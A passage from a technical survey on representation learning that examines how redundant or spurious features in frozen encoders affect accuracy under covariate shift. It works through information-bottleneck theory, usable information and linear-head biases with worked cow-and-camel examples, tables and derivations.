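when z₁ is minimal. The last term is the information about the task that the views do not share, and the minimal representation loses all of it. Their example is a video with its soundtrack. What picture and sound have in common is enough to recognise a person but not to track an object. Designers of contrastive methods usually choose the alterations so that anything the views do not share is useless, an assumption that *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) spells out. It cannot hold for every later task.

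To test this, Wang and colleagues added a second term to the objective of SimCLR, a contrastive method. This term rewards the encoder if another network can reconstruct the image from its representation. They pretrained the encoder on CIFAR-10, froze it and trained linear heads on several datasets.

| Dataset for the head | SimCLR | SimCLR with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, also used for pretraining | 85.8% | 85.8% |
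| Textures | 29.5% | 33.7% |
| Flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| Traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% |

The extra information did not change accuracy on the pretraining dataset but improved it on the others. When the encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied, the gain on flowers shrank to one percentage point (93.5% to 94.5%). Rewarding reconstruction too strongly lowered accuracy again, which the team attributes to useless information entering the representation.

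They also tried the reverse, penalising information that the views do not share. Accuracy barely changed (from 42.8% to 43.2% on flowers), and they conclude that little such information was left to remove. This is weaker evidence than the gains in the table, because they chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on CIFAR-10, which may have favoured a mild one. They did not measure the information in any of these encoders, and used the strength of each added term as a proxy. The theory has a similar gap. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) bounds how far contrastive encoders are from sufficient, but this measure does not reflect redundancy, as the paper's conclusion states.

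### Which irrelevant features networks retain

In early controlled experiments, Hermann and Lampinen (2020, *What shapes feature representations?*) tested what happens to irrelevant features in networks trained with labels. They generated images of an object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks from scratch to recognise one of these properties, using seven classes per property, while the other two varied independently. Then they froze each network and trained linear classifiers to read all three properties from its upper layers.

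Colour, shape and texture could all be partly read from the networks before any training, colour most easily and texture least. Training made the target property easier to read. It only partly suppressed the other two, which became harder to read but could still be identified with accuracy above the 14.3% expected from guessing.

The network did not always keep a feature that predicted the label. When colour and shape always went together, so that either was enough to predict the label, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. Colour was also easier to read than shape in the untrained network.

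A test without images gave a similar result. The input contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and a hard one, which requires combining inputs nonlinearly. The easy feature remained fairly readable even when it had no relation to the label, but the hard one was reliably readable only when the network was using it. This suggests that the irrelevant information that survives training is mostly easy to extract.

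These were small, artificial datasets and older network designs, so the amounts may not carry over to current encoders. But the encoders Sevetlidis trained on wildlife families in 2026 also kept much of the species information present before that training.

### When the bits cannot be counted

Measuring surplus in bits has a technical problem. Most encoders are deterministic, meaning that the same image always gives the same features, and theorists usually treat pixels and features as continuous numbers. Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that if Z is continuous and a deterministic function of a continuous X, then I(X;Z) is infinite. The penalty in the bottleneck objective is then infinite for almost every setting of the weights, so it cannot be used to rank encoders.

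Treating the data as a finite collection of images does not help much. If an encoder gives each of 50,000 equally likely images a different vector, I(X;Z) is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, whatever the vectors are. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) proves that for discrete inputs and several common types of network, I(X;Z) does not depend on the weights.

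Mutual information also ignores scale. The feature c + b/1000 identifies the ground as well as c + b/2 does, but the ground would have only a tiny influence on a typical linear head. Researchers have often rounded features into bins to get finite estimates, but *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warns that such estimates can reflect how tightly the points cluster rather than a loss of information. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) concludes that the estimates reveal more about the estimator and the dataset than about the true mutual information.

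The objection does not always hold, because a function that sends many inputs to the same output can carry a finite amount of information. *GILBO* (2018) gives the example of the sign of a number, which carries 1 bit, and calculates that storing a number between −1 and 1 in the common 32-bit format leaves 26 bits. At that rate, an encoder with 768 features could hold about 20,000 bits, a limit far too loose to be useful.

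Sufficiency, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. I(X;Y|Z) is at most H(Y), so it stays finite, but it is zero for any encoder that gives different inputs different features. Even a network with random weights may do this. In the wildlife experiment, linear heads did poorly on random features, so formal sufficiency is not enough for a user with a linear head.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from a related puzzle. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, but someone without the key can't use it. The paper's remedy is to count only what a given class of predictors can extract. For a class V of heads, and up to minor differences in definition, the usable information is

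I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − (lowest expected log loss that a head in V can achieve from Z).

If V contains every possible head, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Take again two inputs that are each +1 or −1, with their product as the label, this time without noise. The pair contains 1 bit about the label, but a linear head can do no better than guess, so the usable information is zero. An encoder that outputs the product raises it to 1 bit. Processing the data can never increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase usable information, which is much of the benefit of a pretrained encoder. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a representation that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information and low usable information.

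Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, redefined both terms of the bottleneck using the information that heads in V can use. A representation is V-sufficient if it maximises usable information about the label. It is V-minimal if, among V-sufficient representations, it makes heads in V as bad as possible at telling apart examples with the same label. With images labelled cat or dog, for example, this can be measured by splitting the cats into two arbitrary groups, doing the same with the dogs, and checking how well a head can learn the groups. Their objective rewards usable information about the real label and penalises usable information about the arbitrary groups. In practice, they train a few extra heads to predict the groups and adjust the encoder to make those heads fail.

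"Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck" proves that if the input determines the label and the representation Z is V-minimal, every head in V that fits the training data as well as possible also achieves the best possible loss on new data from the same population. The paper's image experiments include a search for the worst such head, one that fits the training data but does badly on the test data. Its log loss was 10.23 without regularisation, 1.82 with a standard approximation to the original information bottleneck and 1.41 with the paper's method. Another experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them as a distraction. Increasing the penalty made the digit harder to read from the representation, and the worst head did better on test images until the penalty grew too strong.

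Dubois and colleagues trained their encoders on the user's own labels, and their guarantee covers only one population. For a frozen encoder, their definitions are more useful than the guarantee, because whether redundant information matters depends on the heads that will use it. The same is true of the information a task needs. They trained encoders for heads of one size and then used them with heads of another. Results were worst when the user's head was much smaller than the one the encoder was trained for.

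### A frozen encoder with adjustable compression

Tavakoli and Bose asked in October 2026 whether compression has to happen while the encoder is learning. They trained an encoder without a rate penalty, froze it, and trained a small compressor on its output for each value of β. Their central quantity is the sufficiency deficit, ε = I(X;Y|Z), where Z is the frozen output.

If ε = 0, compressing Z can do exactly as well on the bottleneck objective as compressing the original input X, for every β. Any encoder that works on X directly can be replaced by one that averages its behaviour over all inputs with the same Z. The averaged encoder needs only Z. It keeps just as much information about the label, because inputs with the same Z have the same label probabilities, and its rate is no higher. So in principle, the extra information in a frozen encoder's output doesn't prevent a later stage from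 producing a minimal representation.

If ε is positive, the loss compared with the best encoder is at most

Φ(ε) = t ln(K − 1) − t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t), with t = √(ε/2),

where K is the number of labels and the units are nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). This form holds for t up to 1 − 1/K. For finite inputs, the loss also comes arbitrarily close to ε or exceeds it at some β, so a deficit always has a cost somewhere.

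The theorem allows any compressor, so an "encoder" that copied the image would also have no deficit, and the compressor would have to do all the work. Tavakoli and Bose show that, in the noisy example with two inputs, a compressor that can only scale the product and add Gaussian noise misses the optimum at every finite β above 1.56, even though the frozen feature is sufficient.

The estimated deficit on real images is the log loss of the frozen network's head minus the log loss of a larger network trained directly on the images. This was calculated for encoders each trained on one of four datasets and for a single encoder trained on all four.

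| Dataset | ε, own encoder (nats) | Φ(ε) | ε, shared encoder (nats) | Φ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.009 | 0.39 | 0.039 | 0.71 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.025 | 0.59 | 0.018 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | −0.001 | 0.00 | 0.049 | 0.78 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 0.011 | 0.43 | 0.084 | 0.96 |

The estimates are small compared with the heads' log loss, which was 0.12 nats on MNIST and between 0.9 and 1.3 nats on the other datasets. The shared encoder has larger deficits on three of the four datasets, probably because the same ten label numbers mean different things in each dataset, so its representation must also encode which dataset an image came from.

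Tavakoli and Bose give two caveats. First, each log loss is only an upper limit on the quantity it stands for, so the difference between the two losses can be too high or too low and does not bound the true deficit. For example, the estimate for CIFAR-10 is negative, which a true deficit cannot be. Second, the guarantee Φ(ε) is about as large as the log loss. On MNIST it is more than three times as large, so it guarantees very little.

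These encoders also differ from the ones most users download. They were small networks trained on the same labels as the final task, and their frozen output was a list of ten class probabilities. Such a list can hold little information about the background, so the low deficits don't show how much surplus information a general-purpose encoder keeps.

The frozen encoders with separate compressors averaged 65.6% accuracy across eight compression levels, compared with 57.3% for networks trained from scratch at each level, and took about half the training time. Most of the accuracy advantage came at strong compression, where some of the networks trained from scratch dropped to chance accuracy. At weak compression, the frozen encoders had higher log loss.

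Under covariate shift, the deficit is multiplied by at most the largest ratio of an input's new probability to its old one. If the proportions of cows and camels on grass and sand are reversed, that ratio is 0.9/0.1, so the deficit can grow at most ninefold. If the new population contains inputs that never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound sets no limit. When the ratio is finite, a deficit of zero stays zero, so features that were sufficient in the old population are still sufficient in the new one, but a head trained on the old population may no longer be right for them.

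## If the labelling rule stays the same, how can extra features cause errors?

Suppose labelled training data is unlimited and the head can compute any function of Z. Under log loss, the best head then outputs P(Y|Z) for every value of Z that occurs in training. These assumptions rule out unlucky samples and inflexible heads, so any avoidable error in a new population must come from a difference between that population and the training population.

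### When extra features do no harm

Take a training population and a new one with the same P(Y|X). Suppose that Z is sufficient for the two populations combined, so inputs with the same value of Z have the same label probabilities, whichever population they come from. Suppose also that every value of Z in the new population occurs in training. Then P(Y|Z) is the same in both. For any value z in the new population,

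P_new(Y|z) = Σ P_new(x|z) P(Y|x),

where the sum runs over the inputs x that the encoder maps to z. The right side is a weighted average of label probabilities. Because Z is sufficient, these probabilities are the same for every input in the sum, so the weights make no difference. The training population has other weights but the same average. The head therefore already outputs the right probabilities for every input in the new population, and no other head could do better, even with access to X itself.

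This proof allows Z to hold any amount of redundant information. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) proved a version that assumes sufficiency only in training, provided the ratio of an input's new probability to its old one stays between two positive limits.

The photographs of cows and camels meet these conditions if the new population reverses the old proportions:

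| Photograph | Share in training | Share in new population | P(cow) in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | 5% | 1 |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 45% | 1 |
| Camel on sand | 45% | 5% | 0 |
| Camel on grass | 5% | 45% | 0 |

With unlimited data, the best head on Z = (c, b) learns the last column and makes no errors in the new population, even though its input includes the ground. So if a real classifier trained on such photographs fails on the beach, the cause must be something the ideal case excludes, such as a limited training set or a restricted head.

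### Feature values that never occurred in training

Now suppose that every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand, so b always equals c. In the new population, all four combinations are equally common. The pair (c, b) is still sufficient in both populations, but half of the new photographs have a value of Z that never occurred in training. The training data determine the head's answers for the two familiar combinations and leave the other two open:

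| Answer for a cow on sand | Answer for a camel on grass | Error in training | Error in new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | camel | 0% | 0% |
| cow | cow | 0% | 25% |
| camel | camel | 0% | 25% |
| camel | cow | 0% | 50% |

The head in the top row uses the animal's shape, and the one in the bottom row uses the ground. All four heads are optimal in training, and more photographs of the same kind would not rule any of them out. If Z = c instead, Z has only two values and both occur in training, so the only optimal head makes no errors in the new population.

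The extra feature b does harm here, even though (c, b) contains no redundant information in training. Because b equals c on every training photograph, the pair holds 1 bit, as much as c alone, and meets the definition of a minimal representation. The pair holds a second bit only in the new population, so measuring redundancy on the training data cannot reveal it.

The assumption that excludes this case has different names in different fields. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. *Contextures* (2025) calls a covariate shift "subpopulation shift" if all the new inputs lie inside the training support, as in the example with reversed proportions, and "domain generalization" if some may lie outside it.

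Extra features make gaps in the training population's support more likely. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) notes that high-dimensional inputs often contain information that is irrelevant to the label but distinguishes the two populations, and that overlap between the populations becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. Twenty background features with two values each have more than a million combinations, and a training population may lack many of them even if it contains every value of each feature.

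A gap in the support removes the guarantee, but the head may still predict well. Johansson and colleagues cite tests in which networks learned from plain handwritten digits and were then tested on digits laid over colour photographs. Although the supports do not overlap, the networks classified more than 55% of the new images correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Accuracy rose above 80% with unlabelled examples of the new images, and above 95% with labelled ones. These networks were not frozen encoders, but the result shows that a model can extrapolate partly correctly to inputs where the training data do not constrain its predictions.

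### A feature that was sufficient only in training

When b always equals c in training, b alone is also sufficient and minimal there. In a new population where all four combinations of b and c are equally common, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow falls from 1 to 1/2. The ground now carries no information about the label, so every head on Z = b is wrong half the time.

In this case, the error comes from a missing feature. No measurement on the training data can reveal that it is missing, because swapping the names of b and c would leave the training distribution unchanged.

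Unlabelled photographs from the new population do not always help either. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two continuous features, which can be restated with cows and camels. In training, all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand. In the new population, this is reversed. Half of the animals in each population have a cow's shape, and half stand on grass, so each feature on its own has the same distribution in both populations. Each feature also predicts the training labels perfectly. But in the new population, a head that uses shape is always right and one that uses the ground is always wrong.

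In this example, b is sufficient in each population separately and takes the same values in both, but P(Y|b) is reversed between them. This is why the no-harm result requires Z to be sufficient for the two populations combined. Johansson and colleagues stress that the example also contains an ideal representation, c, which has the same distribution in both populations and supports a perfect rule. Knowing that such a representation exists is not enough to identify it.

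The theorem of Zhou and colleagues about minimal representations can now be put in symbols. Let T_train be the minimal representation in training and T_ideal the one in their ideal population, where labels and spurious features are unrelated. Both are deterministic functions of the input, every training input can also occur in the ideal population, and its label probabilities are the same there. Theorem 1 is then

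H_train(T_train | T_ideal) = 0,

which means that on training inputs, T_ideal determines T_train. The proof has two steps:

- Inputs with the same value of T_ideal have the same label probabilities. The labelling rule is the same in training, so T_ideal is sufficient there too.
- T_train is minimal in training, so one can compute it from any representation that is sufficient there, including T_ideal.

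Corollary 1 also assumes that the two populations have the same support. The first step then works in the other direction too, so T_train is sufficient in the ideal population. It is also minimal there because it is a function of T_ideal.

If the training and ideal populations do not have equal support, the theorem does not exclude spurious features, because its entropy is computed over the training population. When b always equals c in training, H_train(b|c) = 0, so T_train = b satisfies the theorem. In the ideal population, H_ideal(b|c) is 1 bit, so b is spurious by the paper's definition.

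In the corollary, "almost never" is very different from "never". If one training cow in a million stood on sand and one camel in a million on grass, the supports would be equal, b would no longer be sufficient, and c would be the minimal representation in both populations. With unlimited data, one exception in a million is as good as one in ten. But a real training set of a few thousand photographs would probably contain none, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that real datasets meet the condition of equal support.

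### Latent concept shift

Federici and colleagues measure the change in P(Y|Z) in the same way as concept shift, but with the features in place of the input. With T again recording which population a case comes from, the latent concept shift is

I(Y;T|Z).

The concept shift in the representation, I(Y;T|Z), can be positive even when the concept shift in the inputs, I(Y;T|X), is zero. If Z merges inputs with different label probabilities, P(Y|Z) is an average over them, and that average changes when the inputs' proportions change. Johansson and colleagues likewise observe that covariate shift in X need not be covariate shift in Z.

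Redundant information cannot cause latent concept shift. By the chain rule,

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(Y;X,T|Z) = I(Y;X|Z) + I(Y;T|X,Z).

The last term is zero, because Z is a function of X and the labelling rule does not change. So the latent concept shift is at most I(X;Y|Z), the information about the label that Z loses in the combined population. If Z is sufficient for the combined population, there is no latent concept shift, however many extra features Z contains.

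Federici and colleagues, who again measure error as a divergence, split the error in the new population into lost information and mismatch, as Tavakoli and Bose did for a single population. For a deterministic encoder and a head with predictions q(Y|Z),

error in new population = I_new(X;Y|Z) + D[P_new(Y|Z) ‖ q(Y|Z)].

They call the first part the information loss and the second the latent test error.

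The next table applies this to the photographs with reversed proportions, using the head that performs best in training. The figures are in bits and rounded. The latent concept shift is calculated for a combined population drawn half from each of the two populations.

| Z | Latent concept shift | Information loss | Latent test error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
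| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| a constant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In training, the head on b learned that an animal on grass is a cow with probability 0.9, but the true probability in the new population is 0.1. Most of this head's error is therefore latent test error. With a constant representation, which contains no information, the head predicts 50% for every animal, and this is still correct on average in the new population. The total error with the constant representation is a third of the error with b.

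Federici and colleagues proved a bound that connects latent concept shift with the head's mistakes. For a head that is perfect in training, it reads

JS[P_new(Y|z), q(Y|z)] ≤ I(Y;T|Z=z) / (2α),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, and α is the share of the smaller population. With Z = b, both sides are 0.53 bits, so in this example the bound is exact.

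The bound applies only to values z that occur in both populations, because P(Y|z) is undefined in training for a z that never occurs there. It therefore gives no guarantee for a cow on sand when all the training cows stood on grass. Measuring the latent concept shift requires labels from the new population, which someone about to deploy a classifier usually doesn't have.

### Merging feature values brings populations closer

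Dropping b from (c, b) removed the unseen values in the earlier example. In general, computing a coarser representation from Z can only reduce the divergence between the two populations or leave it unchanged. This is the data-processing inequality.

To see why this holds, let r(x) be the ratio of an input's probability in the new population to its probability in training. For a feature value z, the ratio r(z) is the average of r(x) over the training inputs with that value, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of those ratios. When the proportions are reversed, the ratio for (c, b) is 1/9 for an animal on its usual ground and 9 for one on the other ground. For c alone, it is 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new population from the old is therefore 2.54 bits for (c, b) and zero for c alone.

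This also helps a user who reweights training cases to correct for covariate shift. Jiao and colleagues proved that if Z is sufficient, weights based on r(z) give the same expected loss as weights based on r(x), with equal or lower variance. In a simple model they analyse, if the weights depend on the whole input, each irrelevant feature whose distribution shifts by τ (between −1 and 1) multiplies the leading term of the excess loss by 1 + τ²/3. Ten such features with τ = 0.9 would multiply it by about 11. That term is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, so it approaches zero as the training set grows.

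But a smaller divergence does not show that the right feature is gone. Dropping the shape and keeping the ground also reduces the divergence from 2.54 bits to zero. Johansson and colleagues proved a bound on the error in the new population that makes this risk explicit:

new error ≤ weighted training error + M × support gap + η.

M is the largest possible loss. The support gap is the extra probability, in the new population, of feature values that are rare or absent in training. The last term, η, is the extra loss in the new population caused by Z merging inputs with different labels. It is zero if Z merges no inputs.

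Suppose again that b always equals c in training and that all four combinations are equally common in the new population. Under zero-one loss, M is 1, and the training error is zero for c, b and (c, b). With (c, b), the support gap is 0.5 and η is zero, so the bound is 50%. With b alone, the gap is zero and η is 0.5, so the bound is also 50%. With c alone, the gap and η are both zero.

A user can estimate the support gap from unlabelled photographs of the new population, and would notice that half of them show unfamiliar combinations. Estimating η requires labels from that population. A user who drops the wrong feature therefore replaces a problem they could detect without labels with one they can't. Federici and colleagues also warn that discarding information blindly can increase latent concept shift.

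### Which representations are safe?

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, found the exact conditions under which a representation avoids both problems. They consider a family of populations, one of which the user knows perfectly. The user may choose any head that minimises the expected loss on that population. A representation's score is the loss of the worst such head on another population, averaged over all pairs of populations. A representation is optimal if no other has a lower score.

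Their Theorem 1 states that a representation is optimal if and only if

- it is discriminative, meaning that a single head can predict the label from Z as well as possible across all the populations, and
- its support is the same in every population.

With an optimal representation, a head from one population does as well in another as a model that someone trained there on the original inputs. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

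- Each input has a single best prediction, and it is the same in every population where the input occurs. Under log loss, this is ordinary covariate shift. Under zero-one loss, only the most probable label has to stay the same.
- The set of best predictions is the same in every population. Under zero-one loss, this means that each label is the most probable one for at least some inputs everywhere.
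- Z can take at least as many values as there are different best predictions, and there are at least two of these.
- The loss has a minimum for every distribution of labels.
- Every pair of populations has a positive probability of being the user's training population and new population.
- All variables are discrete.

Ruan and colleagues expect all of these to hold in practice. The second seems doubtful under log loss, where the "best prediction" is a full set of label probabilities, because a population without blurred photographs might lack the intermediate probabilities that occur elsewhere.

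To show that an optimal representation exists, Ruan and colleagues give the same value of Z to all inputs with the same best prediction, a grouping that Sevetlidis calls the Bayes quotient. To show that equal support is necessary, they suppose that some value of Z occurs in the new population but not in training. A head's prediction for that value doesn't affect whether the head is optimal in training, so the worst of the optimal heads predicts wrongly for that value.

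The next table applies the theorem to training photographs in which b always equals c. For each of two possible new populations, it gives the highest error of any head that is optimal in training.

| Z | Discriminative? | Same support? | Worst error if all four combinations are equally common | Worst error if b is always the opposite of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | yes | yes | 0% | 0% |
| (c, b) | yes | no | 50% | 100% |
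| b | no | yes | 50% | 100% |
| a constant | no | yes | 50% | 50% |

The theorem does not require a minimal representation. If all four combinations of c and b occur in every population, (c, b) is as good as c. Under these ideal conditions, redundant information does harm only if it makes Z take values in some populations that do not occur in others.

Equal support is also a weaker requirement than equal distributions, which many methods try to achieve. If camels make up half of the training photographs and 90% of the new ones, even c has different distributions in the two populations. A method that forced them to be equal would have to lose some of the information that distinguishes cows from camels. Johansson and colleagues saw a related effect when they removed some of the ten digits from the new population. A network whose training rewarded equal distributions did worse as more digits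 were removed, although ordinary training should have worked well because every remaining digit had appeared in the training data.

### Why the training population is not enough

To apply the theorem, a user has to know which inputs the new populations contain and how their labels relate to the features. Ruan and colleagues proved that every method needs such knowledge. Their Proposition 1 covers any procedure that chooses an encoder from the training population alone, assuming zero-one loss, a single best constant guess in training and more than one input outside the training support. If the chosen encoder beats a constant representation in some new population that lies outside the training support and contains every label, it does worse than the constant representation in infinitely many other populations.

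The proof constructs new populations on which the head makes errors. Suppose 60% of the training animals are cows, so the best constant guess is "cow". The training photographs include no zebus, which are humped cattle and should be labelled "cow", but the head classifies them as camels. In a new population, 99% of the photographs show zebus and the rest come from the training population. The head is wrong at least 99% of the time, while always guessing "cow" is wrong at most 1% of the time. The labelling rule is unchanged for every training photograph, because none of them shows a zebu. Varying the proportion of zebus gives any number of further examples.

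A related result applies to any encoder that maps some unseen input to a value of Z that never occurred in training. With such an encoder, the worst head that is optimal in training can have an error arbitrarily close to 100% on some new populations.

These results don't take into account how likely each population is. A population made up almost entirely of zebus is possible, but a user may have good reason not to expect one. The networks trained only on plain digits also read digits on colour photographs far better than guessing would. So the proposition rules out a guarantee for every population, but an encoder may still work well on the populations a user actually meets. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the proposition may explain why special training methods often do no better in tests than ordinary training.

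Having several training populations can reveal that a relation varies, but this helps only in part. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) argues that with a limited number of them, nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee success on a new population. It adds that using existing methods to pursue those conditions can violate others that are necessary for success.

The missing knowledge can come from sources other than labels from the new population. Ruan and colleagues propose using captions, because people tend to describe a photograph and a sketch of the same animal in similar words.

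## Why does a trained head use features it does not need?

Extra features do no harm if the data is unlimited, the head is flexible, and every combination of feature values occurs in training. But when a user trains a linear head on a few thousand labelled photographs, many heads may fit equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the user gets. Most procedures favour small weights, either through an explicit penalty or through the way gradient descent works. Small weights can produce large scores only when the features have large values, and a spurious feature may well have larger values than the core one.

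### When the two features always agree

Suppose the encoder outputs the ground at twice the scale of the animal's shape, so that Z = (c, 2b). Every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand. A linear head computes the score w₁c + 2w₂b, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. Because b = c in training, the head fits every label exactly if

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

The weights (1, 0), which use only the shape, satisfy this equation. So do (0, 1/2), which use only the ground, and infinitely many others. The minimum-norm head is the one with the smallest w₁² + w₂². Its weights are proportional to the coefficients 1 and 2 in the equation, which makes them (1/5, 2/5). Their sum of squares is 1/5, compared with 1 for the shape alone and 1/4 for the ground alone.

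For a cow on grass, this head's score is 1/5 + 4/5 = 1. For a cow on sand, it is 1/5 − 4/5 = −3/5, so the head labels the cow a camel. By symmetry, it labels every camel on grass a cow.

Gradient descent finds this head even without a penalty. If the weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 1 to 2, because each step adds a multiple of some training vector and every training vector is (1, 2) or (−1, −2). More generally, if the ground feature has scale s, the score of a cow on sand is (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which is negative when s > 1. Both features predict the training labels equally well, so the sign of this score depends on their relative scale.

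### A penalty on large weights

Exceptions in the training data help, but a penalty can cancel their effect. Let b agree with c in 95% of cases, and let the ground have three times the scale of the shape, so Z = (c, 3b). Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

average of (Y − w₁c − 3w₂b)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of c × b is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the average of c × 3b is 2.7. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

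(1 + λ)w₁ + 2.7w₂ = 1,

2.7w₁ + (9 + λ)w₂ = 2.7.

With D = (1 + λ)(9 + λ) − 7.29, the solution is

w₁ = (1.71 + λ)/D, w₂ = 2.7λ/D.

A cow on sand then has the score w₁ − 3w₂ = (1.71 − 7.1λ)/D.

| Penalty λ | w₁ (shape) | w₂ (ground) | Score of a cow on grass | Score of a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.85 | −0.42 |
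| 10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.46 | −0.34 |

Without a penalty, the head does not use the ground. When the penalty weight λ is above 0.24, the head mislabels every animal on the unusual ground. It is still 95% accurate in the training population, but its accuracy would fall to 5% if the proportions of animals on usual and unusual ground were reversed.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of scale. It rewrites the features as uncorrelated directions. If a direction with variance s contributes v to the score per standard deviation, the penalty for it is λv²/s. The penalty is therefore smaller when the same contribution comes from a direction with a larger variance.

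Whitening rescales each of these directions to variance 1. In the ridge example, this changes the weight on the shape to 1/(1 + λ) and the weight on the ground to 0 at every penalty. In a noisier simulation by Holstege and colleagues, the spurious feature had five times the scale of the core feature and agreed with the label in 90% of 1,000 training cases. Whitening gave almost perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than training cases. But whitening doesn't help when b always equals c, because the training data then vary along only one direction. The score of a cow on sand remains −0.6.

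A user could avoid the problem in the table by setting the penalty to zero, but penalties exist because they often improve predictions when labels are noisy. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this trade-off for linear regression. With no penalty, the head's reliance on the spurious features is zero on average. As the penalty grows, reliance first rises and later falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks all the outputs towards zero. (In the table, the score of a cow on sand moves closer to zero between λ = 1 and λ = 10, but it still has the wrong sign.)

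Bombari and Mondelli also proved that the penalty with the lowest error in the training population lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Their proof assumes uncorrelated core features with equal variance and many more training cases than features. A user who tunes the penalty on held-out photographs from the same source will therefore tend to choose a head that makes some use of the ground, though the theorem doesn't quantify how much.

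### Large margins and the geometric skew

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise log loss instead of squared error. If a linear head can separate the two labels perfectly, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the max-margin head, which has the smallest weights that give every training case a score of at least 1 in the correct direction.

If all four combinations of c and b occur in training, the max-margin head ignores the ground. When the ground feature has scale s, a cow on grass requires w₁ + sw₂ ≥ 1 and a cow on sand requires w₁ − sw₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights (w₁, w₂) that satisfy both are (1, 0), regardless of the scale or how rare the exceptions are. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur point this out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and give two reasons why real classifiers still fail, geometric skew and statistical skew.

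The geometric skew arises because animals vary in how easy they are to recognise. In experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, separating the classes using core features alone required larger weights as the number of training images grew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this is because larger samples contain more rare, difficult cases. The many cows on grass will include some that are hard to recognise, while the few cows on sand may all be easy.

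Suppose the shape feature is 1 for a clearly visible cow and 0.2 for one that is partly hidden, with the opposite signs for camels. The ground has scale 1. The training set contains partly hidden cows on grass but only clearly visible cows on sand, and likewise for camels. A head that uses shape alone needs a weight of 5, with a square of 25, to give the hidden cows a score of 1. A head that also uses the ground has to satisfy

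0.2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

The solution with the smallest sum of squares, only 3.2, is w₁ = 5/3 and w₂ = 2/3. This head fits all the training photographs, but it scores a partly hidden cow on sand at 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and labels it a camel.

The paper's first theorem bounds the weight on a spurious feature of scale 1. Let r be the norm of the weights needed to separate the exceptions by core features alone, divided by the norm needed to separate all the training cases that way. Then

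1 − 2√r ≤ w_spurious ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the example, r is 1/5, the lower bound is 0.11 and the upper bound is 4. If the exceptions are as hard to separate as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the upper bound is zero. As the exceptions become rarer, r shrinks and the lower bound approaches 1.

### Memorising the exceptions

Training for large margins can make a head rely on the spurious feature even when the core feature is equally clear in every case. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, generated data with a core feature equal to the label, a spurious feature ten times as large, and 298 noise features. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases. A linear head trained on 1,000 cases reached 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% in testing. Its test accuracy was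 about 90% where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% where it didn't.

The head had used the spurious feature for most of the training cases and memorised the exceptions by their noise. By a rough calculation, this takes smaller weights than using the core feature alone, which requires a weight of 1. A weight of 1/10 on the spurious feature is enough for the ordinary cases, but it gives the exceptions a score of −1, so weights on the noise features must raise the exceptions' scores by 2. With k exceptions and d noise features, the squares of these noise weights add up to about 4k/d. For 10 exceptions and 300 noise features, the squares of all the weights add up to 0.01 + 0.13 = 0.14, well below the 1 needed for the core feature alone.

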